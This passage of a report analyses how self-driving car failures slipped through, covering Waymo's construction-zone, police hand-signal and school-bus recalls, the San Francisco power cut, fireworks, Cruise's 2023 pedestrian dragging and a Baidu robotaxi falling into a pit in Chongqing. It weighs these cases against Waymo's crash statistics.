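| 19 November | | Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, with no remedy yet |

Road authorities knew about at least some of these closures in advance, since Waymo described the Phoenix roadworks as pre-planned in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo gave two reasons for the failures there and in the Bay Area. Some cars did not recognise the construction zone. In other cases, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, so a car might drive between the cones to get away from one.

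A wrong priority is hard to find with separate tests. A car may stay out of a closed lane when there is no other hazard, and move over correctly for a hazard when the next lane is open. It fails only when it meets a hazard beside a closed lane. An analyst using STPA might find this failure by examining the command "change lane", which is nearly always safe, but not when people are working in the next lane. Waymo did not say which other hazards the cars had been avoiding, or whether its tests had combined them with roadworks.

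The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

The count of eleven later incidents comes from the November recall, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At that pace, Waymo would have had about 27 more between 25 June and the end of September. The published count starts on 1 October, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fix worked for three months before something changed or whether the count omits earlier incidents. Waymo attributes the problem to "unusual circumstances", which is consistent with Koopman's warning that a fix may cover only some varieties of a hazard.

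These errors repeat because the cars share software. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, whereas seven Waymo cars made a similar mistake on the same day in May. Staff can close a road to the whole fleet after the first mistake, but on 9 November three cars still got in.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV said the latest incidents came after corrective action for incidents in May. ABC News reported in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) that Waymo must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before it can return to the freeways. Waymo also paused freeway trips in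 its other markets. It had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. That is true of the eleven autumn incidents, but eleven is too few to show that the risk of a collision was low. Even if each incident had independently had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still have been a 5% chance that none did.

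#### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it was prompted by a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

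This hazard was easy to miss because it depended on timing. A human driver told to wait by an officer keeps waiting when a bus passes in front of the officer. A test in which the officer stays in plain view would not show whether the car does the same. Traffic police could have pointed out this possibility, since vehicles pass in front of them all day. Waymo completed a software update for this defect on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

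### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars were slowing or stopping for these buses and then driving past them too soon.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to an interaction between two parts of its software. One part kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The other predicted what other road users would do next, and Waymo changed it in a release dated 20 August. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to clear the way.

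In STPA's terms, the planner ended the stop too soon. The hazard was already known, since it was in the traffic code and Waymo had plainly programmed a response to it. The company missed that an update had broken that response. Replaying old encounters with school buses is a natural check for this, if the recordings and the simulated bus continue long enough to show the car setting off again. Waymo has not published which school bus tests the August release passed.

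Through its monitoring, Waymo identified an event on 22 September, about a week after it had deployed the release widely, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. By then, eight weeks after that first event, police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, but no car had hit anyone.

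NHTSA had learned of the problem from a media report about a single car that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus, and it then opened an investigation. On 24 November an NHTSA official wrote to Waymo that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and wanted the cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, and asked whether Waymo would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district was requesting an operating rule of the kind described earlier, which would have prevented most encounters with school buses whatever the cause of the fault.

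The violations continued after the update. School officials counted at least five, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The website SelfDrivingCars360, a weaker source, later put the number at 24 or more. In November 2026, a year after the update, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it had failed. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

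This may be partly because Waymo diagnosed the problem too narrowly. It removed one reason its cars drove on too soon, but a car might pass a bus for other reasons, such as not seeing its lights from a side street. A developer can check whether the problem is solved by counting every bus passed illegally, whatever the reason. If it counts only events with the known cause, it will think the problem is solved even if other causes remain.

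Waymo says its cars now handle school buses better than human drivers do. That may be right, since people pass stopped buses often enough that Waymo's Safety Board considered the human rate before deciding on the recall. Outsiders cannot check the claim without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars have encountered, and the recall report does not include that number.

### The San Francisco power cut

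The failure during the power cut of 20 December 2025 was of a different kind, because Waymo's cars had the right rule for the hazard. California drivers must treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop. Three days later, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars were designed to do this and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut.

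The cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. With signals out across much of the city, many requests arrived at once, staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers. These delays contributed to the long stops and the blocking of emergency vehicles described earlier.

If 800 cars each send one question within a few minutes, and 70 assistants each take a minute per question, answering them all takes more than 11 minutes. If the same 800 questions were spread over a whole day, hardly any car would have to wait for a free assistant.

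Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem, because the car would stop, request help from remote staff, receive an answer within seconds and drive on. The danger came from many cars requesting help at once, so a test would need to include the whole fleet and the people supporting it. A hazard analysis could have identified this danger, since remote staff belong in the control structure and an answer can come too late. The city's emergency planners could have identified it too, since they prepare for earthquakes that would knock out power and phone networks together. Waymo has not said whether it had considered a power cut on this scale. It responded by giving cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and by revising its emergency plans.

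### Fireworks on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, someone set off a firework in the middle of a San Francisco junction as a Waymo car with passengers pulled up at the four-way stop. The car drove over the firework as it exploded. Smoke appeared to come from under the car, but nobody was hurt, and Waymo said the car was not damaged. Another Waymo car, with nobody inside, drove over a small firework and caught fire, according to WFTV's *Waymo cars drive over lit fireworks on July 4, company investigates* (2026).

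This hazard comes on a known date each year, and a fire department could have described it in detail. Waymo also knew from experience that a firework could burn a car. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown destroyed one of its cars after somebody threw a firework inside, though that was an attack and not a driving error.

Like the fire hose, a lit firework is small enough to drive over, and judging the danger requires knowing what it will do next. A passenger understood the danger at once from the behaviour of the man in the road. It is not publicly known whether the car failed to detect the firework, classed it as harmless debris, or detected it and set off because it was its turn to go. A failure to detect it would call for better perception, and either of the other explanations would call for a better understanding of the scene. Waymo said it was reviewing the incident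 with the passengers, and there appears to be no recall report on fireworks.

On the same evening, crowds, a traffic jam and low batteries, all ordinary conditions, combined to create another hazard. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that some Waymo cars idled in stalled holiday traffic until their batteries were empty and then blocked the road for hours. A dispatcher who knew the plans for the evening's fireworks display might have foreseen the combination and called cars in to charge beforehand.

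### Cruise's collision of October 2023

The most serious injury among these cases came from the Cruise collision on 2 October 2023. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her beneath it while trying to pull over.

A human driver caused the first impact, which left the car very little time to avoid the second. The failure that a developer could have prevented came after the second impact. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in its January 2024 report that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was meant to clear the lane after a side impact. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her as a person.

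Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but it can do harm when someone is trapped under the car. Any paramedic or firefighter could have pointed this out, since they regularly free people from under vehicles and would not let a driver move the car until somebody had looked underneath. An analyst using STPA also has to ask when the command "pull over" does harm. Neither the recall report nor Exponent's conclusions establish whether Cruise had put this hazard on its list.

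In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, such a collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver, so Cruise could not have relied on road driving to find this hazard in time. Analysis and expert advice were the realistic ways to find it.

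### A construction pit in Chongqing

Failures outside the United States tend to be less well documented. In August 2025, a Baidu Apollo Go robotaxi carrying a passenger fell into a deep construction pit in Chongqing, China. Chinese media reported that people nearby helped her out with a ladder and that she was unhurt.

Road crews put barriers round excavations because drivers fall into them. Engineers call a hole or a drop a negative obstacle. It is harder to detect than a solid object because the sensors must detect missing road surface, often from a shallow angle and only when the car is already close. Baidu does not appear to have published a chronology or a cause for the incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether the car missed the pit, missed the barriers or chose a wrong path around them. The simulator in Baidu's 2026 technical report could presumably reproduce such a site, but Baidu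 does not connect it to the incident.

### Why the crash record can still be good

These cases are a biased sample. When a hazard analysis or a firefighter's warning leads to a correction before launch, nothing happens on the road and nobody writes a report, so a list of failures cannot show what share of hazards a method catches. Most of the failures listed here are Waymo's, partly because Waymo has the largest American fleet and files detailed reports. A less open company might look better because it publishes less.

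Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The result depends on the choice of comparable drivers, but chance is unlikely to explain it. If those drivers had four injury crashes every million miles, they would have had 1,080 over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 194. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so the distance is still too short for a firm comparison.

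Both records can be true because they count different things. Nobody was in the car that floated into the creek. The cars that passed school buses hit no one, and neither did those that entered closed lanes in the autumn. A car that blocks an ambulance adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, even if the ambulance's patient gets worse during the delay. The collision behind the hand-signal recall could count only if someone was hurt.

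Averages also hide rare situations. Suppose a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on nearly all its miles, but a hundred times as many on the one mile in 10,000 where it meets closed lanes or floods. It would still have about 81% fewer overall, but road workers would have good reason to want it off the freeway.

A video of a stranded robotaxi does not show that the cars are more dangerous than the drivers they replace. Showing that would require knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes or drive into flood water, and how often Waymo's cars meet these hazards and handle them correctly. The 7,000 dark signals that the cars handled are one of the few published counts of successes. This count suggests that the cars' problems during the power cut came more from a shortage of remote staff than from a failure to understand traffic lights.

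The table lists which step failed for each hazard. None of the entries is "not listed", because no public document shows which hazards were on the company's list.

| Case | Who could have warned of it | Where it slipped through | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, 2026 | Weather service, local drivers | Detected, wrong response; interim fix incomplete | Whether Waymo had tested floods on fast roads |
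| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Road authorities | Not recognised, or wrong response; fixed incompletely | Which combinations Waymo had tested |
| Officer hidden from view, 2026 | Traffic police | Detected, wrong response once out of sight | Whether tests had included a blocked view |
| School buses, 2025–26 | Traffic law, school staff | Detected, wrong response after an update; fixed incompletely | Which bus tests the update had passed |
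| Power cut, 2025 | City emergency planners | Single junctions handled, remote staff overloaded | Whether Waymo had tested a large outage |
| Lit fireworks, 2026 | Fire department | Unknown | Whether the cars detected the fireworks |
| Person under a Cruise car, 2023 | Paramedics, firefighters | Collision misclassified, so wrong response | Whether Cruise had listed the hazard |
| Pit in Chongqing, 2025 | Road crews | Unknown | Whether the car detected the pit or its barriers |
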